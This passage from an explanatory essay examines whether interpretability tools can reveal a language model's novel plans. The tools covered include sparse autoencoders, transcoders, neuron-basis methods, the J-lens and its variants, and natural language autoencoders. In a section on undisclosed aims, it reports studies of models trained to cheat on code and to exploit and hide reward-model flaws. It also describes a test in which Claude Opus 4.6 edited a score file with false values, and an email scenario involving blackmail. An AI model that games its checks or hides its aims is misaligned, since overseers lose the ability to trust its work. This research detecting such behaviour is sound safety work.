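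If the valve depended on an unnamed property of its gel, the model could describe that property using familiar concepts, name it in its written reasoning, and consult the description whenever the name comes up. It could then plan with a new concept without having a new feature for it. The results of Lepori and colleagues suggest that this would be slower and less reliable than having a dedicated feature, but it might be enough for a design of moderate length.

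The case for new features is stronger if we include those formed during training. A language model that practises on many thousands of problems with checkable answers is in a position somewhat like AlphaZero's, and it may develop features for useful ideas that have no name. If it later used such a feature to write an original proof, the idea would be new to mathematicians, but the model would have learned it in training. A tool with a fixed list of familiar concepts might misread that feature.

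The method of Kharlapenko and colleagues suggests an experiment that could distinguish between the two readings for a single answer. An experimenter would define the unnamed gel property in many different wordings, under many invented names, and average the model's activations for the names. The experimenter would then subtract whatever a few known features can explain from this average and add the remainder to the model's activations in a new prompt that doesn't contain the definition. If the model then designed a valve that relied on the property, the remainder would be working as a feature in its own right. If the remainder helped only when the definition was somewhere in the text, it would be working as a pointer to the definition.

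## Can feature dictionaries and circuit diagrams show a new idea?

An experimenter needs a list of a model's existing features to tell a new feature from a combination of old ones. Researchers build such a list, called a feature dictionary, by training a second network on the model's activations. Unlike a probe, which can find only the fact it was trained to find, a dictionary can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. That would help greatly in studying an original design, provided the dictionary has entries for whatever is original about it.

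### Rewriting an activation as a list

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network called the MLP, whose units are called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

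*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if a model had a million concepts and 100 were active, a nonlinear method could in principle recover them from an activation with about 920 dimensions. A linear method would need about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096, so a model could represent a concept that no linear probe can read reliably.

The standard dictionary is a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers aᵢ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction dᵢ and adds up the results. Leaving out a constant offset,

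h = Σ aᵢdᵢ + e,

where e is the error, the part of h that the sum misses. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

L = ½‖e‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|.

The first term penalises error and the second penalises long lists, with λ setting the strength of the second penalty. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce this penalty by shrinking the numbers and stretching the directions, without shortening the lists. After training, the dictionary stays fixed, and researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

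### The part that makes it new may count as error

Suppose that the model represents the unnamed property of the valve's gel as a vector h of length 1. The dictionary has a feature A for swelling and a feature B for memory, at right angles to each other, and h has a component of 0.6 along each. By Pythagoras' theorem, the two features account for

0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72

of the squared length of h. The other 0.28 is at right angles to both. If no other feature points that way, it goes into e.

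A researcher who saw "swelling" and "memory" on the list might conclude that the model was representing a shape-memory gel, an existing kind of material. Both entries would be correct, but the missing part has a length of √0.28, or about 0.53, nearly as long as either listed component. It may be what makes the property new, but it may also be noise or a familiar concept that the dictionary lacks. The researcher can't distinguish these possibilities from the size of the error.

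Training would add an entry for the property only if the property came up often enough. With λ = 0.1 and only A and B available, the lowest possible loss on h is 0.25, reached when both numbers are 0.5, because the penalty pulls them down from 0.6. An entry pointing exactly along h would cut the loss on that one activation to 0.095. But training minimises the average loss over an enormous number of activations. A concept that appears a handful of times barely affects that average, and one that first appears after training can't affect it.

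Real dictionaries usually have more features than the activation has dimensions, so the leftover direction will slightly resemble some of them. The encoder may then weakly activate unrelated features that account for part of that direction. This would reduce the reconstruction error without making the list of active features a better description of the concept.

Even if every concept in a design is familiar, the list of features may not show how the concepts are paired. This didn't matter for the planned *rabbit*, which is a single word. For the valve, though, the dictionary would also need features for the pairings, or for the tags that bind the concepts together.

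### Familiar concepts in new company

Most new plans probably combine known concepts, so it matters whether a feature dictionary still identifies the right concepts when they first occur together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts. In their simplest case, which has three concepts, the training data pairs A with B and B with C, and the test data pairs A with C. Sparse autoencoders failed to recover the new pair.

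The researchers suspected the encoder, which learns one quick mapping from the combinations in its training data. They kept the autoencoder's directions but replaced the encoder with an algorithm that searches afresh for the best short list for each activation. This hardly helped. The main problem was the learned directions. When the researchers gave the same algorithm the true directions, a classifier using its lists was right about 97% of the time on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts.

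So superposition doesn't by itself make new combinations unreadable. Finding the right directions is the hard part, and it gets harder with scale. An older method that learns its directions together with the slow search reached 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but only with up to about 500 concepts. With many more, it did worse than the probe, and a language model surely has far more than 500.

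The differences were small on real activations. In eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, classifiers averaged 94.6% accuracy with a sparse autoencoder's features, 95.6% with the raw activations and 95.8% with the older method. None of the tasks involved new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds combinations of natural-language concepts from training, so the worst failure has so far been shown only on synthetic data.

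### From a list to a circuit diagram

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with a variant of the dictionary, the transcoder. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation and reproduces the same activation. A transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and reproduces what comes out, so its features can stand in for a step of the model's computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

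ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ aₖ, summed over layers k up to l.

Here ŷₗ is the reconstructed output of the MLP at layer l, aₖ lists the features active at layer k, and Dₖₗ contains the directions in which those features write to layer l. The loss again combines squared error with a penalty for using many features.

The researchers then run the model on one prompt, choose one output token and draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the likely outputs and the errors, meaning whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each point. The arrow from a node s to a feature t has the weight

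A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them. Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns fixed, which makes these direct influences add up exactly to the total input of t.

In the gel example, let t be a feature that promotes the word *pulse*, with connection strengths of 2 from *swelling* and 1 from *memory*. These two features contribute 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the error node contributes 0.9, it supplies a third of the total of 2.7. The diagram improves on the list here because it shows that something unlabeled mattered. But error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the researcher can't trace its source.

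Circuit diagrams work better when the feature dictionary has an entry for every part of the new idea. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the name of a fictional organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and an N, and the model completed the acronym with *DAG*. The diagram showed three main paths, each running from a word, through features that promote its first letter in the right position, to the output. When the researchers suppressed the features for one of the words, the features for its initial weakened too. Because the organisation was fictional, the model had to assemble the acronym, and the diagram shows roughly how it did so.

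An arrow from *light* to *opens* in such a diagram would mean that the *light* feature made the *opens* feature more active. It could easily be misread as meaning that light opens the valve in the design. The diagram for a model about to propose the valve that never starts might include the same arrow, because light and opening are relevant to that device too.

Fixing the attention patterns makes this worse. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picked 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, *B*, to a feature active on the correct option. It did not show how the model had found that option, because the model used attention to find it. Models also seem to rely on attention to match the tags that bind one thing to another, so the original diagrams would leave out most of how a model keeps track of what opens the valve. *Tracing Attention Computation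 Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features, which could expose binding if the dictionary has features for the tags.

### How much do the tools miss?

The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, a dictionary with 10 million features had an error of 11.5%. The gel's missing 0.28 would be hard to notice against Haiku's average error, though the comparison is rough because the 21.7% applies to MLP outputs.

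Errors also build up from layer to layer. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of prompts. This test was fairly demanding because it left out prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident. In one example graph, 80% of the inputs to the important nodes came from features rather than errors, but only 61% of the influence on the output ran along paths made up entirely of features.

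Adding the error nodes back makes the diagram's output match the model's exactly on the prompt being studied, but the mechanism may still differ. The researchers checked this by making the same changes to the diagram and the model and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The method is therefore least reliable for long chains of internal steps, which a worked-out experimental plan would probably need.

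A feature dictionary can fail on unfamiliar text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had prompted the refusal. A request for a new valve would be written in ordinary English, but the unfamiliar part would be in the model's activations. Researchers would struggle to tell how often a dictionary fails there, because they wouldn't know what it should have found.

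Labels can mislead even when the features are good. In a study of how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, researchers mislabeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5. They noticed such mistakes because they could test the features on all 10,000 possible problems. Nobody can list every experimental design, and if a model used a familiar feature in an unfamiliar role, the feature's old label would be wrong without any visible error.

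Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, probes and some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A convincing list of features for a planned experiment would therefore need a control, such as the same analysis of a randomised copy of the model.

These problems help explain why attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph also explains only one output token, and understanding it usually takes an experienced researcher an hour or two, so explaining a design several hundred tokens long would be a very large project.

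The quarter is a rough estimate from March 2025, for one small commercial model and a version of the method that could not explain attention. The best tools could do better or worse than that on the models of late 2026, because the tools have improved but the models have become much more complex. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved much of its effort over the past year from decomposing models completely to research with nearer-term uses in safety. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

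### Reading the neurons directly

Researchers built feature dictionaries because neurons looked unreadable, but several results from 2026 suggest this was too pessimistic. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on all their measures. But in January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through neurons alone.

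Cammarata made the boldest version of the case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, roughly 90% in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often turn out to have developed from one another. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one distinguishes one job from two.

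In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

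Anthropic published similar findings in November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them, using the J-lens as a readout that takes little compute. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes *John* for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, but the connection is clear from its output.

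Neither Cammarata's figures nor Shone and Dunlap's findings come from a test of a novel plan. Cammarata's figures describe what neurons learned to do in training. Shone and Dunlap's closest test is of the recall of facts, which the model has already learned. They found that making the model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) makes a related objection to Goodfire's results in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, arguing that interpretability is needed most when models behave in new ways outside their training data, so the choice of test prompts matters a great deal.

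Reading neurons would still solve part of the problem. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. An MLP's output is therefore the sum of what its neurons add (plus a constant in some models), with no error term. The 0.28 that the dictionary lost would have to appear among the neurons, unless attention heads, which also write to the residual stream, had added it.

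But the neurons are also a fixed list. Their number and output vectors don't change while the model answers, and their descriptions come from text the model has already processed. A new concept would appear as an unfamiliar pattern over familiar neurons. Even if every description were accurate, the researcher would still have to work out what the pattern means. This is easier than interpreting an error node, because each neuron has a description and a traceable cause.

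The pattern might also be faint. If 400 neurons with perpendicular output vectors shared the 0.28 equally, each would contribute a component of √(0.28 / 400), or about 0.026, compared with 0.6 for *swelling*. A method that kept only the strongest activations could easily discard all 400. The 2.9% rise in loss doesn't rule this out, because it is an average over ordinary text, most of which contains no new ideas.

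The patterns may be harder to read in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. The share of neurons fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number rose. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

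The method of Tigges and colleagues could test whether weak activations matter for a new design. An experimenter would pick requests for which the model reliably proposes a working device without written reasoning, then switch off the weakest neurons only while the model reads the request. If the model still wrote fluently about lamps, gels and valves but its devices stopped working, the weak activations would have carried something necessary for the design. As a control, the experimenter would switch off a random set of neurons with the same total contribution. If the devices still worked without the weakest neurons, the experimenter would look for the plan in the strong neurons, which might be few enough to read one by one.

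## What do a model's unspoken words reveal about a plan?

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists tokens that an activation inclines the model to write now or later, which makes it useful for studying plans. Each entry is a token from the model's own vocabulary, so researchers don't have to guess labels from examples. Feature dictionaries and neuron descriptions instead help researchers break an activation into parts.

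### How the lens reads an activation

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds the lens from the effects of very small changes. If the activation at one token changes slightly, the last-layer activations for that token and all later ones change too, and for tiny changes the relation is linear. A matrix called a Jacobian describes it. On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes what the activation generally tends to make the model write with what this particular text happens to do with it. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over the positions in 1,000 prompts:

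J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all t′ ≥ t.

Here t is the position of the changed activation, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Averaging over prompts reduces the influence of effects that occur in only a few of them. If a direction raises the score of *valve* by 5 in one prompt and does nothing in the other 999, its average effect is 0.005. A direction that raises the score by 0.3 in every prompt has an average effect sixty times as large.

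Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, the researchers skip all the later layers and compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h)),

where norm rescales the numbers, W_U is the model's own matrix for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives the list.

An older tool, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the activation, without J. It works well in late layers but gives mostly meaningless fragments in earlier ones. Another, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, and tends to show the answer without the steps before it. Gurnee and colleagues compared both with the J-lens on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found that word most reliably on all six, although through most of the network it was the worst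 of the three at predicting the next token.

The lists make sense only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. Earlier lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers the list turns into a prediction of the next token. In between, the lists can contain words unrelated to the text. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the model wrote only the sentence, but *nine* appeared on the list and then, at later layers, *seven*.

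### A sum of at most 25 words

The lens gives each token a direction in activation space. There are more tokens than dimensions, so enough of these directions added together could produce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many may take part. They define the J-space as everything that a short sum of token directions can express:

h = Σ cᵢvᵢ + r, with every cᵢ ≥ 0 and usually no more than 25 of them above zero.

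Here vᵢ is the direction for token i, cᵢ is its strength, and r is what the sum leaves out. The limit is 25 because, in measurements of the middle layers, adding more directions typically improves the fit no more than adding random ones.

This resembles the sum that a sparse autoencoder produces, with the vocabulary as the dictionary, but the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance of the activations, far less than a sparse autoencoder captures. Because it reconstructs activations poorly, the case for taking it seriously rests on the effects of changing it.

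### Changing a planned rhyme

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and at the start of the second line the list contained *fight*. The model continued, "Prepared to face the coming fight." They then exchanged *fight* for *light*. This kind of swap reads the strengths c of the two words in the activation, exchanges them and writes the result back:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

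where the two columns of V are the directions for *fight* and *light*, and σ exchanges the two entries of c. If the strengths were 0.9 and 0.1, they become 0.1 and 0.9, and everything else in the activation stays the same. The model now ended the line with "morning light".

The change from *coming* to *morning* matters more than the new rhyme because it means the planned word influenced a word before it. This is the backward condition, which Hanna and Ameisen's Qwen-3 models did not meet for rhymes. But the researchers made the swap at every token, so *light* was still in place when the model produced *morning*. The result therefore shows that a word represented in advance can shape the words leading up to it, but not that the model selected the word at the line break and relied on that one activation from then on.

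Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the work. Their responses, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), include a replication by Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda and two students built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts. Nanda considers the rhyme swap clear evidence and accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory. But the poetry test failed in Qwen, which Nanda thinks could be the experimenters' mistake or a sign of a weaker model. Another possibility is that Qwen doesn't plan its rhymes, so the lens had no planned rhyme to find. That would fit Ma and Rui's failure to change rhymes at the line break in the older Qwen3-32B.

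### Changing a step that the model never writes

A scientific plan depends on conclusions the model reaches along the way, so tests of unspoken reasoning may be more relevant than tests on verse. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider first. The word *spider* appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared on the J-lens list. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for *ant*, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

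They repeated this on 50 questions with one unspoken step, each time replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. All three models have since been superseded.

The model seems to use the animal to work out the number, because swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping *8* for *6* directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for *spider* contains some of the direction for *8*, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

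The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters or any representation of the spider would work. They built a representation without the lens by averaging activations over different prompts that imply the same missing word, then subtracting the average over all the missing words. They split this representation into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each on 90 questions. The J-space part typically held 10 to 15% of the variance.

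| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The token directions from the J-lens | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 6% |

The small part produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder had an effect mainly because it led later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. When the researchers blocked that route, the remainder had little effect.

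Nanda's results are less favourable here too. Swapping the unspoken step in Qwen had only a weak effect on its answers, and swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. A model might get from champagne to Paris by adding a general sense of Frenchness to the idea of a capital city, without using *France* as a separate step. At the relevant layers of Sonnet 4.5, swapping the unspoken step worked better than swapping the answer, which counts against that explanation for the larger model.

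Some of the steps on the list are decisions. In one prompt, a model was given a history of choices between A and B, told that the last result had made it happy or sad, and asked to choose again. At the full stop before the answer, the list contained words such as *repeat* in the happy case and *switch* in the sad one. Swapping the two sets of words reversed the choice. This is close to a very small plan, since the model represents what to do before it works out which letter that means.

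Arithmetic gives an example with more steps. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", 21 reached the top of Opus 4.5's list first, then 42, and 49 only in the last few layers. Sonnet 4.5's list also contained *doubled*, and replacing it with *tripled* changed the answer to 70. Replacing 42 with 63 also changed the answer to 70, but replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, because the model then doubled 63 and added 7. The effect of 63 therefore depended on which step's result it replaced. The word on the list is the same in both cases, so something else must mark the step, perhaps the layer at which the number appears.

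Even this successful case has gaps. The 4 never appeared as a separate step, and swapping either 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. An experimenter who trusted the list would think the calculation began with 21. The arithmetic test also failed to replicate in Qwen.

### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every token, they deleted the ten most active token directions across a range of layers, but kept the direction for any word the model was about to write. They measured the effect on 14 tasks.

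Even when its J-space was disrupted across the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging grammar, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. But its performance on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. On mathematics problems, performance dropped much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the written steps held what the J-space otherwise would.

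None of the 14 tasks was to design an experiment. If the pattern carries over, a model that suggests a valve without written reasoning would need its J-space much as it does to write a sonnet. A new design seems more likely to need it than a familiar one, because the researchers propose that the J-space is used when a result has to be available to whichever operation the context requires, and that well-practised processing bypasses it.

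In one of their experiments, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the unspoken word *Spanish* for *French*. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. *Spanish* was on the list about equally often for both tasks, so a word's presence there doesn't show that the model is using it.

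The absence of a word from the list also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text and break each line at the right width, which requires tracking how many characters the lines contain, but no numbers appeared on the list while it did this. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked it for the count. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the count it reported from 46 to 65, but the same kind of swap didn't change where it broke lines.

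The researchers say they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space. This is a serious gap for scientific plans. If bridging ideas like the valve are routine for models, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest, a model could have the complete design even if little of it appeared in the list.

### Aims that a model keeps to itself

The J-lens has also picked up aims that models don't disclose. Gurnee and colleagues tested two models that developers had deliberately given bad aims. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as *fake*, *secretly* and *trick* were prominent on its J-lens list when its answer began with "I", but almost completely absent from a normal model's list. The other had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The J-lens listed *reward* and *bias* at the start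 of its answers to all kinds of questions, including "What is 17 times 23?", while the logit lens found neither word.

Nanda was not very impressed by the first result, since this kind of general misbehaviour is probably easy to detect, but was very impressed by the second, because many researchers had taken a while to find that model's aim. Nanda also warns that such training tends to leave a model representing its special subject all the time, which would make the aim easier to find than in an ordinary model.

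The arithmetic question is the most useful one for studying plans. A model doesn't need the ideas of reward or bias to multiply 17 by 23, so those words reflect a standing disposition rather than a plan for that answer. The word *secretly* might prompt a programmer to check the code, but it doesn't indicate what the model will do to it either.

In other cases, the words relate more closely to a particular action. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. *Manipulation* was on the list as the model typed the false values, and *realistic* was on it as the model wrote the sentence where it decided on the edit. A reader who already knows what the model did can easily connect those two words to the edit, but without the transcript, they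 could fit many other schemes.

### One list, 120 designs

Suppose that the valve becomes a more elaborate device, in which five causes (light, heat, pressure, acid and salt) each trigger one of five effects (open, close, stir, drain and flash). The first cause can go with any of the five effects, the second with any of the remaining four, and so on, which gives

5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120

possible designs. All 120 contain the same ten words. If the J-lens listed exactly those words, with the same strengths each time, the list would be identical for every design. Telling the designs apart takes about 6.9 bits of information (log₂ 120), and the list would supply none of them. Most of the 120 would probably be useless, like the valve that heat opens and light closes.

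Swapping words wouldn't help much either. It worked for *spider* and *ant* because the ant was not part of the original thought. In the new device, *light* and *heat* are both present. If both have a strength of 0.6, exchanging their strengths leaves both at 0.6, so σ(c) − c is zero and the activation doesn't change. If the strengths differ, the swap changes which word is stronger, but not necessarily what either one does.

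As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, a flat list leaves out such relations. In another of the invited commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues suggest how a model might represent them. It might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, while the vocabulary has only *dog*. For the device, 25 entries such as "light as opener" would be enough, and each design would use a different set of five.

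The pairing could also lie outside the J-space, as the probe results in *A Bag of Concepts?* suggest. Or the model might keep the pairs apart by position, with *light* and *open* at one token and *heat* and *close* at another. Researchers could then guess the pairing by comparing lists across tokens, and test the guess by changing one token at a time.

The loss of relations already causes trouble in practice. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI agent J-lens lists from six transcripts and asked it to assess 18 claims about what the model had been representing. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 42. Among other things, the agent had to judge whether the model had represented that this answer achieved a hidden goal. The lists contained *reward*, *contestant* and *rejection*, and the agent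 found the evidence suggestive but far from conclusive. It averaged 4.5 out of 10 on that transcript and did much better on one about a planned rhyme, where the answer is a word.

### How much can the J-space hold?

Ten words would fit easily into a limit of 25, but the limit counts directions, and several directions often describe one idea. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache raise this point in their commentary. Twenty-five seems high to them compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory, and they suspect it reflects redundant words for different aspects of a single object or scene.

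Further experiments by Gurnee and colleagues support them. The model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers counted how many of those words were in the J-lens's top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read appeared across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few, so it was evidently representing the category. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals dropped out of the top 25 within a few words.

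A model may therefore be unable to represent a device with five causes and five effects at one token, especially if it also has to represent which cause goes with which effect. The comparison with a random list of words is a little unfair, because the parts of its own design are more useful for a model to remember. Attention can also retrieve parts from earlier tokens, so the whole plan doesn't have to be represented at one token.

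Working something out seems to take up more of the model's capacity than holding it in mind. The model could hold two unrelated concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, at the same token. When it had to hold one concept and solve a short sum, the concept and the sum rarely appeared at the same token, and the answer to the sum appeared somewhere on the lists in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only task. This matters for a plan because the model has to work out later steps while keeping the earlier ones available.

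Dehaene and Naccache also note that the J-space has no units of its own, since its directions run through the same neurons that do everything else, and that it lacks the feedback loops that let a brain sustain and rework one idea. A few tokens usually rank far above the rest on a J-lens list, they add, as one would expect from a system that imitates discrete symbols. They argue that high-level thought in people combines symbols according to a grammar. So far, researchers have used the lens to find something like the symbols, but they would need to find the grammar to tell the 120 designs apart.

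Butlin and colleagues point out that the count could also be too low, because the lens cannot detect concepts that have no token of their own.

### Beyond single tokens

The restriction to single tokens affects many ordinary words. *Photosynthesis* shows up as *phot* and *blackmail* as *black*, and a reader has to guess the rest. A concept that no one has named is even harder to recognise, because it may be spread thinly over dozens of loosely related tokens. Gurnee and colleagues report that some lists make no sense to them. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise. The unnamed property of the valve's gel might produce such a list, and a researcher could reasonably dismiss it.

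Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduce the J++ lens, which helps reduce the noise. It groups similar activations at each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor lists. They report that it reveals intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens. But it still applies one matrix per layer and returns a list of single tokens, so it would not distinguish between the 120 designs.

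Gurnee and colleagues also developed a lens for whole words, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages and computed

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average for the word, μ is the average for all words, and Σ (here a matrix, not a sum) describes how activations normally vary. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best distinguishes contexts calling for this word from all the others.

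The template lens lists *photosynthesis* and *blackmail* as whole words. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing *Tchaikovsky* with *Beethoven* changed its answer from Russian to German, which the ordinary J-lens could not do using the first fragments of the two names. But the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, and someone has to choose its words in advance, so nobody could have included the gel property before the model came up with it.

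Some vocabularies include longer expressions, such as Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases that mean "what does this mean" and "this sentence". Nanda and the students found that these tokens tend to appear on the J-lens list when a text is ambiguous, for instance at the end of a line that might be prose or verse, shortly before words such as *poem*. When they pushed the activations away from these tokens, Qwen more often missed the joke in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and praised the nutritional value of eggs. Deleting the tokens' directions had little effect, and the results are preliminary. If they hold up, a J-lens list can include procedures the model is about to carry out, which make up most of a plan, as well as the things it is thinking about.

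The oracle lens reveals the most, because it can express relations. Gurnee and colleagues trained one model to turn phrases into directions like those of the template lens, then froze it. They trained a second model to propose short phrases whose directions add up to as much of a given activation as possible. After the researchers rescaled Haiku 4.5's activations to even out their usual variation, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average. In a test where the model reads emails about an executive's affair, the J-lens gave *black*, while the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". For a piece of faulty code, the oracle lens gave "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug.

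For the valve, "light opens the valve" would be short enough for such a lens and would distinguish the working design from the one that fails. But the word order would be informative only if the first model assigned clearly different directions to "light opens the valve" and "heat opens the valve", and the activation matched one much better than the other. Otherwise the second model could write a definite pairing that it had supplied itself.

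## Can a plan be read out in full sentences?

The oracle lens describes an activation in a few short phrases, while a natural language autoencoder describes it in full sentences, which can express relations as well as topics. These sentences could state whether light or heat opens the valve and give the order of the steps, or explain a concept that has no name. But a clear description of a plan is useful only if it accurately describes what the activation represents, which is hard to check.

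### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build the autoencoder from two adapted copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of four or five short passages. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and turns it into an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error,

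L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so descriptions that lead to good reconstructions become more likely. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. The fraction is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average.

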